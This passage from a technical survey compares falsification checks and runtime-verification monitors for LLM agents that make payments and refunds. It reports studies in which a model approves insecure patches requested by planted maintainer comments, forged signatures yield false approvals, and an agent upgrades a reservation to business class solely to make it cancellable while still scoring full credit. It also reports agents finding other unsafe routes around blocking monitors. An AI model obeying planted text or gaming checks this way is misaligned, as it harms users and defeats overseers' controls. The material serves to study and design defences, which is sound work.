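Several experiments suggest that models are especially lenient towards their own errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on checking answers to questions about medical images. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than another model's, even after adjustment for how convincing each model's errors were in general. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), recent reasoning models gained most from a checker in a different model family, less from one in the same family, and almost nothing from checking themselves. Stronger models were also more likely to accept their own wrong solutions.

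*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews of 30 documents (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the 150 errors. One review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%, or about 21 more errors.

The gain may have come from the second reviewer's ability rather than from using a different model. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the original model. Song also could not fully verify the records of the same-model reviews, and excluded one run because its findings might not have been raw model output.

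Different models can make the same mistakes too. Song cites an analysis by Kim and colleagues (2025) in which pairs of models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If their errors were independent and a question had three equally likely wrong answers, they would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more similar errors, so this problem may persist as models improve.

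None of these experiments had a model write falsifiers for an agent's next action, so they are only indirect evidence for having a second model write them. It seems worth trying for payments, with a capable model from another family that sees the task and the agent's observations. The second model should add to the first model's list instead of replacing it, because the two reviewers in Song's experiment found partly different errors. However, a longer list would cause more false blocks.

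### Evidence that is out of reach

Some evidence exists only after the agent acts. In the household game, a probe can't test the falsifier "the drawer is empty", because opening a drawer counts as a write. Opening it to find out does little harm, since the agent can close it again, but the agent can't try a purchase and then reverse it in the same way.

Other evidence never enters the environment. If Priya cancelled by phone, the apps contain exactly what they would if she had come to dinner. A checker that blocks the request in 30% of such cases would also block it in 30% of the cases where she did come, because it can't tell the two apart. A stricter checker would catch more errors, but it would also block more correct requests at the same rate.

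Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, tested models in pairs of situations that looked identical but differed in a hidden fact, such as whether a manager had approved an expense. In one experiment, they added an authenticated statement that the sender had authority to make the claim. Claude and Nemotron became 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to choose the protected action when the claim was false. The increase was about as large when the claim was true, so the models trusted the claim more without becoming better at judging it.

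Before a high-stakes write, the agent can ask someone who knows the relevant fact. It can also start with a small or reversible step and check the result before continuing.

### Evidence that is false

A check can also pass a wrong action because the evidence it relies on is wrong. Zhu and colleagues describe a request to reimburse $100 when the official record shows no approval. The payment tool requires signatures from two of three approvers, so an attacker who controls two approvers can produce a valid proof of an approval that never happened, and the tool accepts it.

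The signature check still prevents many errors. When the proof was invalid, Nemotron and Llama requested the protected action in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials, respectively, and the tool blocked every request. It could not catch false claims with valid signatures because it checked only who had signed.

Zhu and colleagues measure this exposure with the "authority cut", the smallest number of signers who could together authorise a false claim:

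*κ* = min |*Q*|,

where *Q* ranges over the groups whose signatures the tool accepts. It is 1 if any single approver is enough, and 2 if the tool needs two of three. By analogy, a checker that settles a falsifier from one text message has an authority cut of 1. Anybody with access to Priya's phone could have her dropped from the split. Comparing her message with a restaurant booking that she cannot edit would require two sources to be wrong.

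Somebody may also plant the false evidence in text that the agent reads. Khullar and colleagues added code comments that appeared to come from the project's maintainers and asked for insecure methods. They then kept the patches in which a model had complied. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch in the conversation where it wrote the patch as in a new conversation. A checker with the agent's full history also reads the planted text, so the text can influence the checker too. Probes don't solve this if they return more text from the same source.

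### Evidence that has gone out of date

Evidence that was true when the agent checked it can be false by the time the agent writes. The agent reads something in one step, another person or program changes it, and the agent relies on the outdated reading in a later step. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, and *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the term to language-model agents.

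*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) describes this problem for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agent chooses an action based on what the screen shows, but the screen may change before the action takes effect. An agent can also look too soon, before the screen has finished responding to its last action. For example, if a list of payment requests looks empty because it is still loading, a checker could wrongly rule out the falsifier that the user has already sent a request.

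How much this matters depends on the age of the evidence. Suppose something relevant to the dinner bill changes once a day on average, at random times. The chance of a change within *t* days is then 1 − *e*^(−*t*), which is about 0.14% for a message list that the checker read two minutes before the write and about 12% for one that the agent read three hours before. BlackSwan lets the model settle a falsifier by rereading its history, so on a long task the evidence may be much older than the check.

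Checking again just before the write shortens the gap between check and write but doesn't close it. A web page can keep changing while the language model chooses an action. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) traces this problem to browsers having no operation that checks a page and acts on it in one indivisible step.

A strict check for changes also causes false blocks. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads that a data snapshot has passed validation and decides to put it into use. A routine audit note then gives the snapshot a new version number. A failed validation would also change the version number, but only the failure would make the action wrong. A check that compares version numbers would stop the agent in both cases. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend testing, at the moment of the write, the facts that govern the decision.

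Rechecking the facts just before the write works well when code can test them. It is harder when a model has to interpret a message, because the model takes several seconds and another message can arrive in that time. A reasonable compromise is to have code look for new messages just before the write and return to the model only if there are any.

### Instructions that evidence cannot settle

Many vague instructions become clear once the agent looks at the environment. Jiang and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to order the items on an emailed checklist when the shopping cart already contains three other items. The instruction doesn't mention those items, but an agent that inspects the cart can notice them and order only what is on the list.

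Other instructions remain unclear after the agent has read everything. Suppose the restaurant's receipt lists what each guest ordered, and one guest had only soup. "Split the bill" could mean equal shares of $24 or that each guest pays for what they ordered. The receipt, the invitation and the messages fit both meanings. If the user has always divided bills equally, that favours the first meaning but does not refute the second.

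BlackSwan defers doubts of this kind, so the agent acts on whichever meaning it chose for the draft.

If the model confirmed them instead, it might reject an equal split because the receipt lists separate orders, then reject a split by order because the user said "split". After alternating twice, the agent would reach its limit on redrafts and run the fourth draft even if the checker had just rejected it, so what the guests owed would depend on where that limit was set. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that refutation cannot resolve real ambiguity and may raise the same issue in draft after draft, adding to the cost.

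A better checker would not help here, so the agent should ask the user, preferably before it drafts any requests.

### A safeguard for each kind of miss

In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi assumes that the agent makes mistakes but does not work against the check. The other methods here and the safeguards below rely on the same assumption.

| Kind of miss | What a check before the write can see | Additional safeguard |
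|---|---|---|
| The agent never proposes a needed step | Nothing, unless a related write or the final action prompts a search | A list of requirements from the start of the task, which code compares with the log of what the agent opened and changed |
| No falsifier describes the error | The evidence is available, but nothing leads the model to it | Extra falsifiers from a capable model in another family |
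| The evidence exists only after the act | Nothing yet | A small or reversible first step, followed by a check of its result |
| The evidence never enters the environment | The same records whether the step is right or wrong | A question to somebody who knows, at least before costly writes |
| The evidence is false | A convincing record or message | A second source that the same person cannot alter |
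| The evidence is out of date | The state at the time of the last read | A test of the deciding facts at the moment of the write, ideally in the same operation |
| The instruction has two meanings | Evidence that fits both | A question to the user before the first write |

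## How falsification checks relate to runtime verification

Programs that monitor and stop other programs are much older than LLM agents. In runtime verification, a branch of computer science, a monitor compares what a system does with a formal specification, an explicit rule about which sequences of actions are acceptable. A falsification check also looks for evidence against an action, but the model generates its falsifiers for each step. The two methods catch different errors, and an agent that can spend money probably needs both.

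### Events, traces and monitors

A monitor treats a system's behaviour as a series of events. For an agent, each tool call can be an event, with its arguments and result. The events so far form a trace, which the monitor reads to return a verdict on whether it satisfies the specification. Ferrando and Cardoso point out in *RVPLAN* (2022) that a monitor needs no model of the system and examines only the run that happens. It takes less computation than a method that explores every possible run. This suits language models, because a monitor can check a payment without any account of why the model proposed it.

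Researchers usually write the specifications in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "since" to ordinary logic.

### Rules that a run can refute

Consider two rules for an agent that handles bills: "never pay the same bill twice" and "eventually reply to the sender". A second payment breaks the first rule for good, because nothing the agent does later can change the fact that it paid twice. Computer scientists call such a trace a bad prefix. Formally, a finite trace *u* is a bad prefix for a rule *φ* if

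for every continuation *w*, the run *uw* violates *φ*.

The rule about replying has no bad prefixes, because the agent could still reply after any length of silence, and the run would then satisfy the rule.

Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart developed a version of temporal logic with three verdicts to capture this difference. "False" means the trace is a bad prefix, "true" means no continuation can violate the rule, and "inconclusive" covers everything else.

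| Trace so far | Never pay the same bill twice | Eventually reply |
|---|---|---|
| Read the bill, pay it | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Read the bill, pay it, pay it again | False | Inconclusive |
| Read the bill, pay it, reply | Inconclusive | True |

A monitor can refute the payment rule but never prove it, just as observing swans can refute "all swans are white" but never prove it. The reverse is true of the reply rule, which is like the claim "there is a black swan".

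Some rules can never be confirmed or refuted at runtime. Suppose an agent must eventually reply to every message. At any point, it could still answer every outstanding message, but a later message could also go unanswered. A rule is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would settle whether the rule holds. The reply rule is not monitorable, so a monitor would report "inconclusive" forever.

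A deadline solves the problem. The bad prefixes of "reply within an hour" are the traces in which an hour passes without a reply. The end of a task works much like a deadline. Once the agent proposes to finish, a monitor can refute "reply before finishing" by finding no reply in the trace. *Soteria* waits until this point to check rules about required later steps, and BlackSwan's check on the final action has a similar purpose.

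### From detecting to preventing

Preventing a second payment is more useful than detecting it. Ferrando and Cardoso, in *Failure Handling in BDI Plans via Runtime Enforcement* (2023), use the term "runtime enforcement" for monitors that make a system comply with a rule. They work with agents programmed with explicit beliefs, goals and plans, and they attach a "safety shield" to a plan. The shield checks every command before it runs and blocks any that would break the rule. The agent then tries another plan for the same goal. The shield applies its rule until the plan ends, whereas the agent checks a plan's ordinary starting conditions only once.

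An enforcing monitor adds the proposed action *a* to the trace *u* and blocks the action if *ua* is a bad prefix. Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that can only watch a run and halt it cannot enforce a rule such as "eventually reply". A silent agent could still reply later, so it has not broken the rule at any point, and halting it would guarantee that it never replies.

Some rules also concern the result of a call, which is not available to the monitor beforehand. *Soteria* rechecks those rules after the call, when any write has already taken effect.

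### Why "confirmed" does not mean "false"

BlackSwan's three verdicts only loosely resemble the monitor's. A confirmed falsifier in BlackSwan and a "false" verdict from the monitor can both stop a write. But the monitor's "false" is final, given the rule and the trace, while a confirmed falsifier is a model's judgement, which more evidence could reverse.

"Dismissed" is much weaker than "true" because it removes only one objection. Even when every falsifier has failed to refute a step, the step's status is closer to "inconclusive" than to "true".

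"Deferred" and "inconclusive" both leave a question open, though usually for different reasons. The monitor has the whole trace so far and is missing only events that haven't happened yet, while the checker often lacks a fact about the past, such as whether Priya phoned to cancel.

The methods also differ in more practical ways:

| | Runtime verification | Falsification check |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule | Usually a person, before the run | The agent's own model, after it has drafted the step |
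| What the rule covers | Every run of the system | One step of one run |
| How exact the check is | Code gives the same verdict on the same trace every time | A model interprets the evidence and can misread it |
| What a pass guarantees | The trace so far breaks none of the written rules | The checker confirmed none of the listed falsifiers |

The stronger guarantee of runtime verification depends on correctly written rules, because a monitor with a mistranslated rule will consistently give the wrong verdict. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) conclude that writing the specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

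### Another meaning of "falsification"

Engineers who design cars, aircraft and other software-controlled machines use "falsification" in a different sense, to mean running a simulation many times to search for inputs that make the design violate its specification. For example, the specification might require an engine to stay below 4,500 revolutions per minute. If one pattern of throttle and braking produces a peak of 4,100, the margin is 400, and the search algorithm tries similar patterns that might reduce the margin further.

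This search happens offline, before anybody drives the car, and if it succeeds, it reveals a fault in the design. A runtime falsification check tests whether one pending action is wrong, not whether the agent's design is faulty.

### Monitoring a planner's assumptions

RVPLAN is an early link between the two approaches, because its monitors check for evidence against a plan's assumptions. Ferrando and Cardoso illustrate it with a rover that inspects tanks of radioactive material. A planner computes a route over a grid, but by the time the rover moves, an object may have blocked a cell or the radiation may have spread.

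RVPLAN takes the preconditions from the planner's definition of each action and turns them into temporal logic. For a move to the right from cell *c*₀ to cell *c*₁, part of the rule is

H(right(*c*₀, *c*₁) → ⊖(¬occupied(*c*₁) S empty(*c*₁))).

H means "always", ⊖ means "at the previous moment" and S means "since". The rover may move into *c*₁ only if it has already observed that the cell was empty and has not since observed that it was occupied. If the monitor reports a violation, the rover can avoid a collision, although RVPLAN itself does not choose a new route.

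The program can write rules for the particular moves in a plan or general rules for every possible move. Either kind takes less than a tenth of a second to write. Monitors for particular moves are quicker to build for plans of up to about 70 steps. The general monitor is quicker to build for longer plans and stays valid when the plan changes.

The monitor checks only what the rover has observed. If something rolls into the cell unseen, the last observation still records the cell as empty, so the rule holds. The monitor is also limited by the planner's definitions. An agent that splits a dinner bill assumes that everybody on the invitation came, but RVPLAN could monitor that assumption only if somebody had listed it as a precondition of requesting money.

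### Proving a plan, then watching it

*Soteria* applies formal rules both before and during an agent's run. A language model first translates a company's written policy into formulas, and people then check them clause by clause. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24 formulas for an airline's service desk, 33 for a shop, and 41 for Toolathlon, a set of longer tasks with files and other tools. One airline formula requires that before every cancellation, the agent has checked that the customer has not flown any part of that reservation.

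For each request, the model writes a plan in a small programming language with branches. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, then tries to prove that every call meets its preconditions, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the policy. If a proof fails, the model receives the error and revises the plan, up to a limit. Dafny can therefore reject a plan for omitting a later step. For example, one Toolathlon rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. Dafny can reject a plan without this step before the agent writes anything, while a monitor could not refute the run until the agent tried to finish.

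The proof covers the plan, but the agent may depart from it, so a monitor also checks each call. In the usual mode, the agent may make any call that breaks no rule, such as an unplanned lookup of a second reservation the customer mentioned. A stricter mode allows only the calls in the plan and would block that harmless lookup.

In each pair of results for Claude Opus 4.6, the lower figure counts only tasks that the agent completed without breaking a formula.

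| Benchmark | No monitor | AgentSpec | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, 50 tasks | 64.0%, or 52.0% without violations | 62.0%, or 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Shop, 114 tasks | 53.5%, or 46.5% | 44.7%, or 37.7% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon, 43 tasks | 30.2%, or 11.6% | 27.9%, or 9.3% | 18.6% |

Soteria's runs contained no violations with any of the four models tested. That result was nearly guaranteed, because the evaluation counts violations of the same formulas that the monitor enforces. The developers also corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results. The experiment shows that the monitor enforces its rules, but it is weaker evidence that the rules capture the policy.

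The large gain on the shop's tasks seems to come mostly from the plan. Without the plan, Opus often gathered everything it needed and then passed the customer to a human, and it made the expected write in only 57% of the tasks that required one. On Toolathlon, the guarded agent completed fewer tasks overall, but more of them without a violation.

*Soteria*'s advantage over other monitors is less certain with a smaller model. In five airline runs with GPT-5.4-mini and a lower limit on revisions, it averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The difference in compliance was clearer, since AgentSpec kept only 91.2% of tasks free of violations.

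One of the unguarded runs shows how an agent can satisfy a formula and still defeat its purpose. The airline allows cancellation of business-class tickets, so the agent upgraded a customer's reservation to business class and then cancelled it. The run received full credit on the benchmark. The eligibility formula requires an earlier lookup that showed a business-class cabin, so an agent that looked the reservation up again after the upgrade would satisfy it. A falsifier could describe the trick directly as "an earlier step changed this reservation only to make it eligible".

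### Rules derived from the instruction

A company can spend a few hours writing formulas for its refund policy, but doing so for a single request to tidy a disk is hardly practical. *RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) has a language model derive the rules from the user's instruction. The model writes them in Prolog, a logic programming language, as a series of steps, each with preconditions and results. It also lists dangerous patterns in the agent's commands, such as one that would delete a whole disk.

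Before each action, code consults the pattern list and checks whether earlier steps have established the action's preconditions. It can approve the action, approve it if the user confirms, send it back for revision, or reject it. If the agent tries to finish before the last step, the code sends that back too.

One of the paper's examples shows how a rule can lose part of an instruction. The user wants to send Alice $500 if their balance exceeds $1,000. The derived plan is to check the balance and then make the transfer. The transfer's precondition is that the agent knows the balance, and neither step compares the balance with $1,000. If the account held $700, the code would let the transfer proceed to the user's confirmation once the agent had checked the balance. Batole and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier enforces the derived specification, not the user's actual goal.

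The RefineAct evaluation used 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools. With RefineAct, the share of tasks with a safety failure fell from 77% to 39%, and the average helpfulness score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3. The checks added about 20 seconds per task, mostly from writing the rules and the plan at the start.

RefineAct's verifier approved 50.7% of 1,081 proposed actions outright and another 21.4% subject to confirmation. It sent back 27.0% and rejected 0.9%. Most objections concerned steps in the wrong order or attempts to finish too early, which code can recognise easily. After an objection, the agent found an acceptable action within three attempts in 68% of cases, ranging from 95% for software development to 51% for household devices and robots. Like BlackSwan, RefineAct may run an unapproved non-final action when the attempts run out.

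The 77% and 39% are hard to interpret for two reasons. RefineAct inserts the user's confirmation and a statement of approval into the record, apparently without a real person answering. A language model then graded the runs, and it may have rated an action as safer because the record contained an approval. RefineAct's plan also came from o1, a stronger model than the GPT-4o mini that ran the unchecked agent, so better planning may explain some of the improvement.

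### Rules by hand and rules by forecast

AgentSpec, the other monitor in the comparison with Soteria, has simpler rules. Each has a trigger, such as a call to a particular tool, and a condition to test when the trigger occurs. Users or a language model can write the rules. According to Batole and colleagues, AgentSpec's developers report that it prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents. It did worse with the airline's rules, perhaps because its format cannot express all of them.

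A rule that fires only at the last moment may be too late to help, like a monitor that detects a collision as the car hits something. ProbGuard tries to act earlier by estimating how likely the agent is to reach a dangerous state. *Pro2Guard* (Wang and Sun, 2025) describes what appears to be an early version of ProbGuard.

One way to build a runtime monitor is to record many runs, reduce each moment to a few true-or-false conditions, and count how often one combination follows another. These counts give a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. In one example, the dangerous state is a microwave running with a fork inside. The estimated chance of reaching that state is 4% at the start of a task and 34% once the fork is in the microwave. With a limit of 5%, the monitor intervenes before anyone switches the microwave on.

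By the same estimate, two-thirds of the runs that reach that point never become dangerous, so a low limit stops many harmless runs. When Wang and Sun set the limit at 10% and halted the agent, they intervened in 93.6% of unsafe tasks, but the agent completed only 17.5% of tasks. When they tuned the limit and asked the model to reconsider instead, they caught 65.4% of unsafe tasks and the agent completed 80.4% of tasks.

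A forecast of this kind relies on what usually happens after a similar state, so it contains no evidence that this agent plans to heat the fork. A falsifier can test for such a plan directly by checking the instruction and the next call.

### Two refunds

Suppose an airline's agent may refund a reservation only after looking it up, must take the amount from that lookup, and needs a supervisor's approval for anything over $500. *Soteria* has a formula for the lookup and the amount. In simplified form, it says:

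for every refund *c*, there is an earlier lookup *l* such that *l* and *c* concern the same reservation and the amount in *c* comes from the result of *l*.

Two customers are named Ana Silva, and one of them writes to ask for a refund on a cancelled flight. The agent looks up the other one's $320 reservation and drafts a refund to her.

The monitor finds an earlier lookup of the same reservation, an amount that came from that lookup, and a total below $500, so it passes the refund. A falsification check could stop the refund. The model writes the falsifier "the email address on the reservation is not the one the customer wrote from", a probe confirms that the addresses differ, and the agent then looks for the right Ana Silva.

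*Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that could make the same mistake. Its planner tracks whether information is available but not whom it concerns. Before each call, code checks that every argument has a source. After the call, a language model judges whether the result fits the request, with the verdict "Supported", "Contradicted" or "Unknown". Shrestha and colleagues note that this later check cannot undo an action aimed at the wrong target.

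A better rule would catch some of these errors. The shop's formulas in *Soteria* require an order to belong to the customer the agent is serving, and a similar rule would block this refund if the airline had identified the customer correctly. It would not catch the error if Ana had two reservations and the agent chose the wrong one.

Now suppose the agent has the right Ana Silva and the right reservation, but the refund is $640 and no supervisor has approved it. The model looks for evidence of a wrong person, a wrong amount or an earlier refund, and dismisses all three falsifiers. The refund is exactly what the customer asked for, but the monitor blocks it because the trace contains no approval.

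| Draft refund | Policy monitor | Falsification check |
|---|---|---|
| $320 to the wrong Ana Silva | Passes | Blocks |
| $640 to the right one, without approval | Blocks | Passes |
| $640 to the right one, with approval | Passes | Passes |

The model might have listed the missing approval as a falsifier if the policy had been in its context. But the airline would then depend on the model to list it for every refund.

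### Combining the two checks

A simple way to combine them is to run the monitor on both sides of the falsification check:

```
for draft 1 to 4:
    write = the agent's next proposed write
    if trace + write breaks a rule:
        tell the agent which rule, and start the next draft
    test the falsifiers, passing every probe through the monitor
    if a falsifier is confirmed:
        give the agent the evidence, and start the next draft
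    if trace + write still breaks no rule:
        run write and stop
ask a person
```

The monitor runs first because it takes little compute and a forbidden refund needs no further investigation. RefineAct's verifier sent back or rejected about 28% of proposed actions. If the monitor stopped a similar share, running it first would avoid more than a quarter of the calls to the slower check.

The monitor also has to check probes. An agent might open another customer's profile to test the wrong-customer falsifier, which changes nothing but may break a privacy rule. The monitor runs again just before the write because the situation can change during the falsification check. If it also receives events from other agents, it can detect that one of them has already issued the refund.

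The falsification check is especially useful after the monitor has blocked a draft, because the agent now knows which condition it failed and may meet it in a way nobody wanted, as with the upgrade to business class. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents had found other unsafe routes. This single study needs replication, but it suggests that blocking alone does little to produce good work.

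None of the experiments described here tested a policy monitor together with a falsification check, so the size of the benefit from combining them is unknown. Using both would also block more correct writes. If the monitor wrongly stopped 2% of correct writes and the falsification check 7%, independently of each other, together they would stop almost 9%.

Blocks from confirmed falsifiers and blocks from policy rules also need different treatment when the agent runs out of drafts. New evidence may overturn a confirmed falsifier, so a user could reasonably review the falsifier and allow the write. Dismissing a list of falsifiers does not justify overriding a policy, and BlackSwan's exception for the fourth draft should never apply to a policy rule. If the rule is wrong, it will block every correct redraft. The case should then go to someone who has the authority to change the rule, before the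 agent finds a way around it.
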